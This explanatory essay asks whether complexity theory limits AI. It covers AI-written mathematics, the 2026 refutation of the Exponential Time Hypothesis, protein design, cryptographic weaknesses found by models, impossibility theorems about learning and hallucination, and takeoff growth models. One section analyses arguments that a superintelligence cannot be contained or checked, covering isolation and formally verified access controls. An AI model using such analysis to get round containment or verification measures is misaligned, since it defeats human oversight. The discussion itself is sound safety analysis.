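Mathematical proof is a more recent example. A computer can quickly check a fully written-out proof, so finding one of limited length is an NP problem. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls an old joke that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven Millennium Prizes, because they could use the result to solve the other six problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics, produced without a fast general method for solving NP problems. Aaronson (2026) reports that the company tried about 4,000 problems, so the AI failed on roughly nine in ten. Fortnow now struggles to think of real-world tasks, apart from breaking codes, that require P = NP.

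People can also change the problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot that is bad at recognising its surroundings can follow markers on the floor. An AI that controls its environment has more opportunities to do this than one that must solve each problem as given.

### Faster machines and small advantages

The claim that the best agent solves only slightly larger problems depends on how quickly the work grows. Suppose one agent has a million times as much computing power as another, or a program that runs a million times as fast:

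| Steps needed | Largest problem it can solve in the same time |
|---|---|
| $n$ | A million times larger |
| $n^2$ | A thousand times larger |
| $n^3$ | A hundred times larger |
| $1.618^n$ | 29 more variables |
| $2^n$ | 20 more variables |

Naam's argument holds for the last two rows, but his figure for chemistry belongs in the second row. A chemist who could simulate molecules a thousand times larger would have a large advantage.

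Small advantages can matter too. Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at about 2882, and the leading chess program in 2016 was rated about 3358. By the standard formula, the program would score 94 per cent against Carlsen in a single game, and Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A shipping company with a profit margin of only a few per cent could undercut its rivals by removing the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes.

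In each of these examples, a small edge decides a contest. When there is no rival, a route that is 1 per cent shorter only saves 1 per cent of the fuel. How much an AI would gain from being slightly better therefore depends on the task. The inference from one AI to many is weaker still, because a million AIs that each do a modest amount of useful work could transform an economy.

Gwern also replies to Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who argued that computationally hard mathematics would always leave work for people. Chess and Go become very hard as the board grows, yet computers already beat every human player at both. OpenAI's October results suggest that mathematics was also a poor example for Myhrvold to choose.

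Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. His objections refute the claim that AI must have small effects, but they don't show that the effects will be large.

### Protein folding

Naam also called some forms of protein folding exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. If each of 100 links could take three positions, there would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ possible shapes. Trying them all at $10^{16}$ a second would take more than $10^{24}$ years. In 1998 computer scientists proved that even a simplified version of the problem, in which the chain lies on a grid, is NP-hard.

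In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind competition about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. It didn't have to solve the NP-hard problem for every possible chain, because evolution favours proteins that fold reliably in seconds or less, and related proteins tend to have similar shapes. AlphaFold learned these patterns from roughly 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had already measured. It predicts the final shape without simulating how the chain folds. It is less reliable for flexible parts of proteins and for the effects of small mutations.

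Someone designing a new protein has even more freedom, because they can choose a chain whose shape is easy to predict. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins that bind to chosen targets, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound in laboratory tests. If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance, a laboratory that makes 20 of them has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The AI can therefore be useful without predicting every protein correctly, but somebody still has to make and test the proteins.

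### Materials that have to be made and measured

*Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons*, an essay by titotal, the critic of the falling-apple claim, makes a better case than Naam's. Its argument is about specific quantities that scientists need but can't calculate accurately.

One hard problem is calculating a material's band gap, the energy an electron needs to break free and carry current. The band gap determines whether the material would work in a solar cell or a transistor. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons, but its exact solution depends on all their positions at once. The repeating unit of a silicon crystal has two atoms with 28 electrons in total, and each electron's position has three coordinates. Recording the solution at ten values of each coordinate would take $10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

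Physicists usually work instead with the density of electrons at each point in space, which needs only three coordinates however many electrons there are. But nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy in this method, so physicists approximate it. The standard approximations give silicon a band gap of about 0.6 electronvolts, roughly half the measured 1.1. More accurate methods take much more computing. A researcher who needs a reliable answer for a new material therefore usually makes the material and measures it, and titotal expects an AI would have to do the same.

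An AI might find better approximations, or learn from measured band gaps as AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures. Gwern suggests that quantum computers could simulate some chemistry directly. None of these approaches needs an exact solution to the equation for every material, so the figure of $10^{84}$ doesn't rule them out. But a method that has learned from known materials may fail on an unfamiliar one, and only a measurement would reveal the failure. This is a serious objection to stories in which an AI designs an entirely new technology by thought alone and it works the first time. The objection is weaker if the AI has a laboratory, because it could calculate roughly, make the best hundred candidates and learn from the results.

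### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Nobody has proved that any NP-hard problem is as difficult as it seems, so claims about hardness rely on conjectures. One of the most widely used was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT that AI disproved in October 2026. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assumed the hypothesis or something stronger. Refuting it required a method that solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in fewer than $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps for every fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, once $n$ is large enough.

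An internal Claude model found such a method on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI's model found one the same day. Both methods count all the solutions to a 3-SAT problem, which is harder than finding a single solution.

Anthropic's algorithm turns the problem into a network of $K$ nodes. Each pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and each node has a table with a number for every combination of its strings. The number of solutions is the product of the nodes' numbers, summed over all possible strings. The algorithm rewrites parts of this sum as sums and differences of simpler terms, merges groups of nodes within each term, and repeats these steps on the smaller network.

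Each extra level of merging lets the algorithm handle the square of the previous number of nodes and divides the exponent in the running time by $\sqrt{2}$. Squaring $K$ doubles its logarithm, so a network of $K$ nodes allows about $\log_2 \log_2 K$ levels. Together they multiply the exponent by

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^{\log_2 \log_2 K} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\log_2 K}}$$

This is where the $\sqrt{\log n}$ in the algorithm's running time comes from, and why the gains come so slowly. Halving the exponent takes two levels, which means raising the number of nodes to the fourth power.

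Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem as typed, but a reader has to confirm that the typed theorem is the intended one. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked OpenAI's typed theorem and found that it correctly states the result for a slightly slower algorithm, which still refutes the hypothesis. The Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, and in early November an outside researcher, Carlos Toledo, reported further machine checks that extended the results to a model of an ordinary computer. Within days of the announcements, two computer scientists wrote simpler proofs, which Fortnow recommends in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

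### What the refutation changed

The formula for the running time, $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$, hides a constant in the exponent. Even if that constant were 1, the algorithm would be faster than trying every setting only with more than 65,536 variables, and faster than the 1985 method only with more than about $5 \times 10^{25}$. The real constants are far worse. Szeider calculated that the algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper tries every setting when there are fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. A version in an appendix does the same below $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, a number with 39,457 digits.

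Better engineering won't close this gap. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* improved Anthropic's method for problems with as many conditions as variables, cutting the size at which it starts to beat older methods from $2^{33858}$ conditions to about $2^{420}$. That is still far more than any computer could store. A practical version would need each level of merging to save much more than it does now, and no known construction achieves this.

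Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the guess-and-learn programs that people already use. He also notes that it doesn't improve on the best exact method for the travelling salesman problem, which still takes roughly $2^n$ steps. Translating that problem into 3-SAT creates so many extra variables that the saving disappears.

The refutation did show that experts can be wrong about which problems are hard. Fortnow admitted in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of the hypothesis, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove it soon. It was disproved ten years later. The conjecture about three numbers that add up to zero, also disproved in October, was that no method could take substantially fewer than $n^2$ steps. The new method takes about $n^{1.9992}$,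 which saves less than 2 per cent of the steps on a list of a billion numbers.

Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing such conjectures two years earlier, and published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). For the three-number problem, his main evidence was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed. His further reason for believing P ≠ NP was that a fast method for 3-SAT would lead to fast methods for every other problem in NP. This makes P ≠ NP more believable than the conjectures that were disproved, though Gasarch says it is not a proof. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), none of OpenAI's October results brings a solution to P versus NP closer.

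### A limit that became firmer

OpenAI's October release also included a proof, checked in Lean, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for some problems even a rough answer is hard to find. The conjecture concerns a long list of equations, each giving the difference between two unknown numbers in clock arithmetic, where counting returns to zero on reaching some large prime. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that even if some choice of the unknowns satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding a choice that satisfies at least 1 per cent is NP-hard.

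This matters for more practical problems. Suppose a museum wants to put as few cameras as possible at the ends of its corridors, with at least one camera watching each corridor. A simple method is to pick any unwatched corridor, put cameras at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is watched. The corridors picked this way never share an end, so any plan needs a separate camera for each of them. The simple method uses two for each, which is at most twice the minimum. Khot's conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee a fixed ratio below two, unless P = NP. Until October this conclusion depended on both the conjecture and P ≠ NP, but now it depends only on P ≠ NP.

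The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof with Khot and others. She traces its main innovation to a new kind of code, a way to encode data so that a few random checks reveal errors. Aaronson quotes her first impression of the proof as "alien craziness", but by the end of October she was explaining it to other researchers in lectures.

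The theorem limits Gwern's suggestion that an AI can settle for approximate answers, because for some problems no fast method can guarantee a good one. But it concerns only the worst case. A real museum's floor plan may be easy, and a program may find the best arrangement for it without guaranteeing the same for every museum.

### Codes that protect the internet

Cryptography needs problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key, at the key size in use. A code is useless if only its worst case is hard, because attackers will go after typical messages. NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that a problem is hard for typical keys, and some important codes rely on problems that are probably not NP-hard, such as finding the prime factors of a large number.

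On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies rescheduled their own switch to those standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

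Such a discovery can matter even though the refutation in October did not. Suppose an attacker has to search $2^{128}$ keys on a cluster that tests $3 \times 10^{21}$ a second, which takes 3.6 billion years. If someone finds a flaw that reduces the work to $2^{80}$ steps, the search takes seven minutes. A code has a fixed key length, so an attacker needs a saving only at that length, whereas the new 3-SAT algorithms save no time on problems of any practical size.

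Both companies only had to find weaknesses in particular codes, not show that P = NP or that whole classes of problems are easier than people thought. Attackers often don't even need to find a weakness in the code. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained secrets without solving the underlying mathematical problem, including intercepting computers in the post to add hardware, tapping cables and stealing keys.

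## Theorems said to show that AI cannot be built, trusted or checked

Some researchers have applied theorems to AI itself, arguing that nobody can build a human-like AI by training it on data, that language models must fail at hard tasks, or that nobody can check whether a powerful AI is safe. Each theorem shows that no method works in every case, whether the cases are sources of data, tasks or programs. The researchers then conclude that methods will fail in the cases that matter. As with protein folding, that conclusion needs evidence about those cases, which the theorem doesn't provide.

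### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to build a human-like AI from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer can draw as many error-free examples as needed from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and can use any training method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find an algorithm $A$, described by a program of at most some length $K$, such that

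$$p \ge \frac{h}{m} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that $A$ responds to a randomly drawn situation as a person might, $m$ is the number of possible behaviours, $h$ is the number of those behaviours that people might show in any one situation, and $n$ is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. If people might give any of 10 replies out of a possible 1,000, choosing at random produces a human-like reply 1 per cent of the time, and the AI only has to do slightly better. The training method is also allowed to fail most of the time.

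The proof connects this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to tell which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard. An engineer with a fast training method for the original task could run it on the labelled strings and test the result on new ones. A score clearly above chance would mean that a short program predicts the labels. The training method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

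Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning human-like behaviour from data would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They argue that any AI people build in the next few decades would be a "decoy" that only seems human.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning during the proof. At first it describes human behaviour, but when the proof introduces the puzzle, it becomes any source of data that a fast program can generate. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on the puzzle's strings, so it wouldn't have to solve an NP-hard problem. For example, children learn to speak from examples but can't work out an arbitrary cipher that way. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

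Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would work if $\mathcal{D}$ described the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The proof would then show that no computer can learn to label them, although neural networks had learned to by 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Human behaviour has structure that a training method can exploit. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. Guerzhoy compares ignoring this structure to calling a particular list of conditions hard to solve because 3-SAT is NP-hard. A computer can solve the list quickly if each condition involves only two variables.

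To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it includes patterns no fast method can learn. People can follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper, including some that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could infer the algorithm from the output. But learning may be easier if the training data include the written steps. The data may also include the algorithm as computer code, in which case the AI wouldn't have to infer it.

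The proof by van Rooij and colleagues does not establish a minimum difficulty for the task real engineers face. They argue that this task is harder than Dr. Ingenia's because real engineers have imperfect data, but Dr. Ingenia's task is harder in another way, because the proof requires a method that works for every source of data.

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that training on data can't produce human-like AI, not that it will. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that success isn't inevitable. But they also claim that current AI systems don't meet even the low standard in their definition, which is hard to believe. A chatbot's answer to an ordinary question is far more likely than a random string of words to be something a person might say.

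### A fixed amount of computing per step

A second argument concerns how much computing a language model does. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, note that a transformer processes $N$ tokens by comparing them with one another. If it represents each token by $d$ numbers, the number of operations is proportional to $N^2 d$. The total depends on the length of the prompt and not on its difficulty. The small model Llama-3.2-3B performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or set an algebra puzzle.

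According to Sikka and Sikka's theorem, a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" when its prompt contains a task whose work grows at least as fast as $n^3$, where $n$ is smaller than $N$. By this they mean that it will answer wrongly or be right only by accident. The proof uses a 1965 theorem that computers can solve some problems in a given time but not in substantially less. They conclude that AI agents can't reliably carry out such tasks or check each other's work on them.

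The theorem compares rates of growth, which may not matter at ordinary sizes. With a 17-token prompt, $n$ is at most 16 and a task of $n^3$ steps takes 4,096 steps, while the model performs 109 billion operations, or about 6.4 billion per token. At that rate, the task would need more steps than the model performs only with a prompt of at least 80,000 tokens. A model can still fail at much smaller tasks, because its fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can do one after another.

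Writing out the reasoning removes that restriction. The model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues, so a longer answer allows a longer calculation. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this is enough, because each step is still limited and models can't write enough tokens. They cite a 2025 study by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models failed at larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

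| Discs | Moves | Tokens, at ten per move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 11 billion |

The limit on each step doesn't prevent a model from solving the puzzle, because each move is easy. The number of tokens is a constraint, but it depends on how long developers let the model run. Claude wrote 14 million tokens to find its 3-SAT algorithm, which is more than 20 discs would need. Thirty discs would need more tokens than that, but they would also take a person 34 years at one move a second.

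A model that can run other programs doesn't have to write out every step, because it can write a few lines of code that print the moves. Sikka and Sikka also use matrix multiplication as an example. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second.

Their example of checking is the travelling salesman problem. They calculate that confirming the shortest route through 20 cities means comparing about $10^{17}$ routes, but this assumes the checker can't use shortcuts. A standard exact method takes a few hundred million steps, and a model could run it and compare the result with the proposed route.

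Outside programs can also catch a model's mistakes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that hallucinations do little harm when a model writes formal proofs, because a proof checker rejects every invalid one and the model has to try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had already found a proof in the 1990s, so this is better evidence that AI can carry out long, exact work than that it can find new ideas.

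Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one model alone, and that developers are combining models with more rigorous software. So their theorem limits only what a model can calculate without writing enough steps or getting outside help. Even then, the model can avoid giving a false answer by replying that it can't do the calculation.

Other researchers have used the halting problem to show that every language model must answer some questions wrongly. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this but argues that such errors can be made extremely rare. A model could be wrong about infinitely many possible questions and still be wrong about fewer than one in a million of those that people ask.

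### Deciding whether a program will do harm

The halting problem is also the basis of an argument that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence. Turing proved by contradiction that no program can always determine whether another will stop. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. The decider would be wrong in both cases, because the program would run forever if the output was "stops" and stop if the output was "runs forever".

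Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, extend this to harm. Suppose a program called Harm could always tell whether another program, given a particular input, would harm people. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run $T$ on $I$.
2. Harm people.

The new program reaches the second instruction only if $T$ stops. Harm could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm cannot exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack.

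Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act. They also infer from Rice's theorem that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. By the same reasoning, no general procedure can tell whether a program plays good chess, but people find out by playing against it.

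The theorem shows that no checker can stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one, which is how the paper defines containment. It doesn't rule out a checker that approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects all others. Such a checker would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one. How useful it would be depends on how many useful programs it could approve.

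The proof also assumes that running $T$ is harmless because $T$ is isolated from the outside world. The undecidability result therefore doesn't rule out containment by isolation, in which a program can compute anything but can't act on the outside world. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would give up the benefits of a superintelligence, and that any channel for communicating with people would carry risks.

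The paper illustrates how hard such questions can be with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When it was written, there were about 40 programs with five internal states that nobody had been able to show would or would not stop. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. No general method can settle the question for programs of every size, but people settled it for this size by studying the remaining programs individually.

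### Programs built to be checked

Programmers can make checking easier by limiting what a program can do. For example, if every loop runs at most a fixed number of times, the program must stop. A limit on memory also helps, because a program with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed input has only finitely many states. It must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so in principle a checker can always find out which. In practice, there are far too many states to check one by one, so checkers need proofs that cover many at once.

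Alfonseca and colleagues thought that such proofs were available only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with a company called Theorem, wrote proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Work of this kind had previously taken experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs took a few weeks.

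The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into statements about every possible input under 64 megabytes. Claude then proved that the compiled test programs would always exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, too many to test them all. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs. Claude had to fix bugs in some libraries first, and it couldn't find proofs for some other programs.

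These results apply to a simplified model of a computer that runs one sequence of instructions at a time with a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that a proof covers only the model and the specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. It argues that AI has made proofs so much easier to produce that the main difficulty is now choosing the right model and specification.

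This difficulty is much greater for an advanced AI. "Never harms people" has no exact definition, unlike "never crashes", and an AI's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody arranged to make proofs easy. Verification is more promising for the ordinary software around an AI, such as a program that controls which files it can open. A proof could show that this program never grants access to a file outside an approved list, whatever the AI requests, but not that the AI would do no harm with the files on the list.

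Some arguments about self-improvement are based on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that reasons within such a system therefore can't prove that all its own reasoning is sound. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists a related result, Löb's theorem, as a limit on verification. But an AI can improve itself without proving that all its reasoning is sound. For example, it can test a new version, or prove that a faster piece of code always gives the same answers as the old one.

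## How far and how fast a takeoff could go

If AI systems can improve themselves, they could keep improving until better designs run out. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research. A Forethought research note estimates how far this could go, treating better software, better chips and more chips as separate sources of effective compute.

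| Source of growth | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | Comparison with human learning |
| Better chips | 6 | Landauer's limit |
| More chips, powered from Earth | 5 | Sunlight reaching Earth and AI's share of electricity |
| More chips, using all the Sun's output | 14 | The Sun's total output and AI's share of electricity |

The factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Better software alone could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. Better chips bring the total to 18. More chips bring it to 23 with power from Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's output.

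Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, describe what six orders of magnitude might mean. A company that started with 30,000 AIs, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, might end up with 30 million far more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast.

### The hardware estimates

Much of the hardware estimate comes from physics. The six orders of magnitude of improvement in chips are calculated from Landauer's limit and a guess that each FLOP erases ten bits, though present transistor technology can deliver only about two of those six orders.

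The five orders of magnitude for production on Earth include a hundredfold rise in AI's share of the world's electricity, from a starting share that Forethought put at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. That rise is a guess about economics, and Gartner's forecast for 2026 already implies a share of about 0.6 per cent. The rest comes from using solar power to capture about a third of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. By the heat calculation given earlier, even perfectly efficient black panels would then warm the planet by about 10 °C before feedbacks. Forethought deliberately sets human constraints aside. Capturing a tenth of that energy would limit the warming to about 1 °C and lower the ceiling by one order of magnitude.

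### The software estimate

Forethought derived the 12 orders of magnitude for software from a comparison with human learning, not from a law of physics. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so one must be the best, but nobody can calculate how good it is. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, 30 years of learning take about $10^{24}$ FLOP. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would need $10^{29}$ FLOP of training and that each operation would be as useful as one in a brain. Training would then be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Forethought added another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because human learning is itself far from ideal, which gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

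The first step now looks too large. At recent growth rates, the biggest training runs in 2026 would use about $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Starting from that figure lowers the midpoint to about 10. Davidson and Houlden start from $10^{28}$ FLOP, allow for error in both directions, and get a range of 6 to 16.

Their list of possible improvements on human learning shows where the other 4 to 10 come from:

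| Improvement | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More training data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the advantages of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
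| Better communication between AIs than between people | 3 to 10 times |

These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because they suspected that the list counts some gains twice, and they admit to "a fair amount of guesswork".

The largest item applies the language-model rule of 20 tokens per parameter to the brain's roughly $10^{14}$ synapses. A person who takes in one piece of data a second gets only $10^9$ pieces in 30 years, far fewer than 20 per synapse. But the rule may not apply to brains, and a second of sight and hearing could easily count as more than one piece of data. Without this item, the list gives 3 to 9 orders of magnitude.

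The comparison may also leave out work that evolution did. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that AI will level off near human ability. In the comments, its author suggests that evolution may have programmed the brain in advance, so that a lifetime of learning only fine-tunes it. However, the human genome holds only about $10^9$ bits, too few to set $10^{14}$ synapses individually. Evolution could have supplied a good learning method but little detailed knowledge, and AI developers would have to discover such a method only once.

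Davidson and Houlden use "twelve orders of magnitude" to mean that better software could produce an AI as capable as one trained today with $10^{40}$ FLOP. It can't mean that training an expert-level AI will take that much less compute, because a training run that takes $10^{28}$ FLOP today would then take $10^{16}$, or one second on a single 2026 chip. Nobody has trained an AI with anything close to $10^{40}$ FLOP, so we can only extrapolate what such an AI could do. The largest past gain they cite is two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2.

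### A simple growth model

A high ceiling doesn't make growth fast. Davidson and Houlden model a takeoff in which AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Let $S$ be the level of software, where doubling $S$ is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,S^{p} \times S^{1-\beta}$$

where $a$ is a constant. The exponent $p$ describes how much extra AI researchers speed up progress. It is below 1 because they duplicate one another's work and compete for computers to run experiments. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

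The outcome depends mainly on the returns to research, $r = p/\beta$. This is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software takes

$$2^{p(1/r - 1)}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is above 1, progress speeds up, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

Suppose the first doubling takes 11 days, about eight times as fast as Davidson and Houlden's estimate for recent progress, and $p$ is 0.3, their middle estimate. If $r$ stays constant, the model gives these times:

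| Returns to research, $r$ | Time to improve a thousandfold | Time to improve by 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22 months | 22,000 years |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 3 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 2.5 months | 4 months |

The ceiling is the same in every row, yet the time to reach it varies from four months to longer than recorded history.

Returns would probably fall as the best ideas ran out. Davidson and Houlden therefore subtract a fixed amount from $r$ at each doubling, so that $r$ reaches zero at the ceiling. If $r$ starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 40 doublings away (about 12 orders of magnitude), $r$ drops below 1 after seven doublings. So progress speeds up for only about the first two orders of magnitude and slows over the remaining ten.

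They ran the model many times with parameter values drawn from wide ranges, including 0.4 to 3.6 for $r$. In about 60 per cent of runs, AI progressed at least as much within one year as it would in three years at recent rates. In about 20 per cent, it progressed at least as much as it would in ten years at those rates.

### Are the returns above 1?

Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that they probably are, because AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. For example, the computing needed to run image recognition at a given level of accuracy fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017. Progress could be held back by limited computing for experiments and by training runs that take months, but more efficient algorithms would make both experiments and training faster.

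*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses returns of about 1.25, based on a study of software in areas such as computer vision and chess. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes that study's evidence as inconclusive.

Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. They start at 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to 4, because better training also makes AI more capable and developers keep finding better ways to use trained models. They then lower it to 1.2 to allow for fixed hardware and discoveries becoming harder to make. A modest error in any of these adjustments could move the result below 1.

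*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that a shortage of computing power for experiments cuts the returns by a factor of about three, to below 1. It proposes measuring the effect directly, for instance by randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers.

The dispute is partly about whether thinking can replace experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's model, multiplying the number of AI researchers by a million without adding chips multiplies research input by about a thousand, before allowing for duplicated work. If every useful idea needs a large experiment, most of those researchers would be waiting for computing time.

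### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that people who expect AI to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans need much stronger evidence that rapid growth will last. He points to a 1960 model that extrapolated population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. World population has grown more slowly than the model predicted, and the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion.

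Good ideas also get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving exponentially because companies put far more people and money into it. AI could also supply extra researchers, and $\beta$ in the growth model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad's evidence shows that returns diminish, but whether $r$ is below 1 depends on how quickly they do.

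Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, which follows the same logic as Amdahl's law, is harder to answer. Mines, factories and power plants could all slow hardware down, and a software takeoff still has to wait for experiments. He also cites physical constraints such as heat and the size of atoms, but these leave room for chips to improve by several orders of magnitude.

Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasting. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

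However, Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities also rises in a straight line, by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in 2024, compared with 6 for other models. Neither scale measures how much faster a better AI does research, which the growth model depends on.

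Thorstad accepts that the increasing difficulty of finding ideas may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. His argument is therefore stronger against growth by 12 orders of magnitude than against a brief acceleration.

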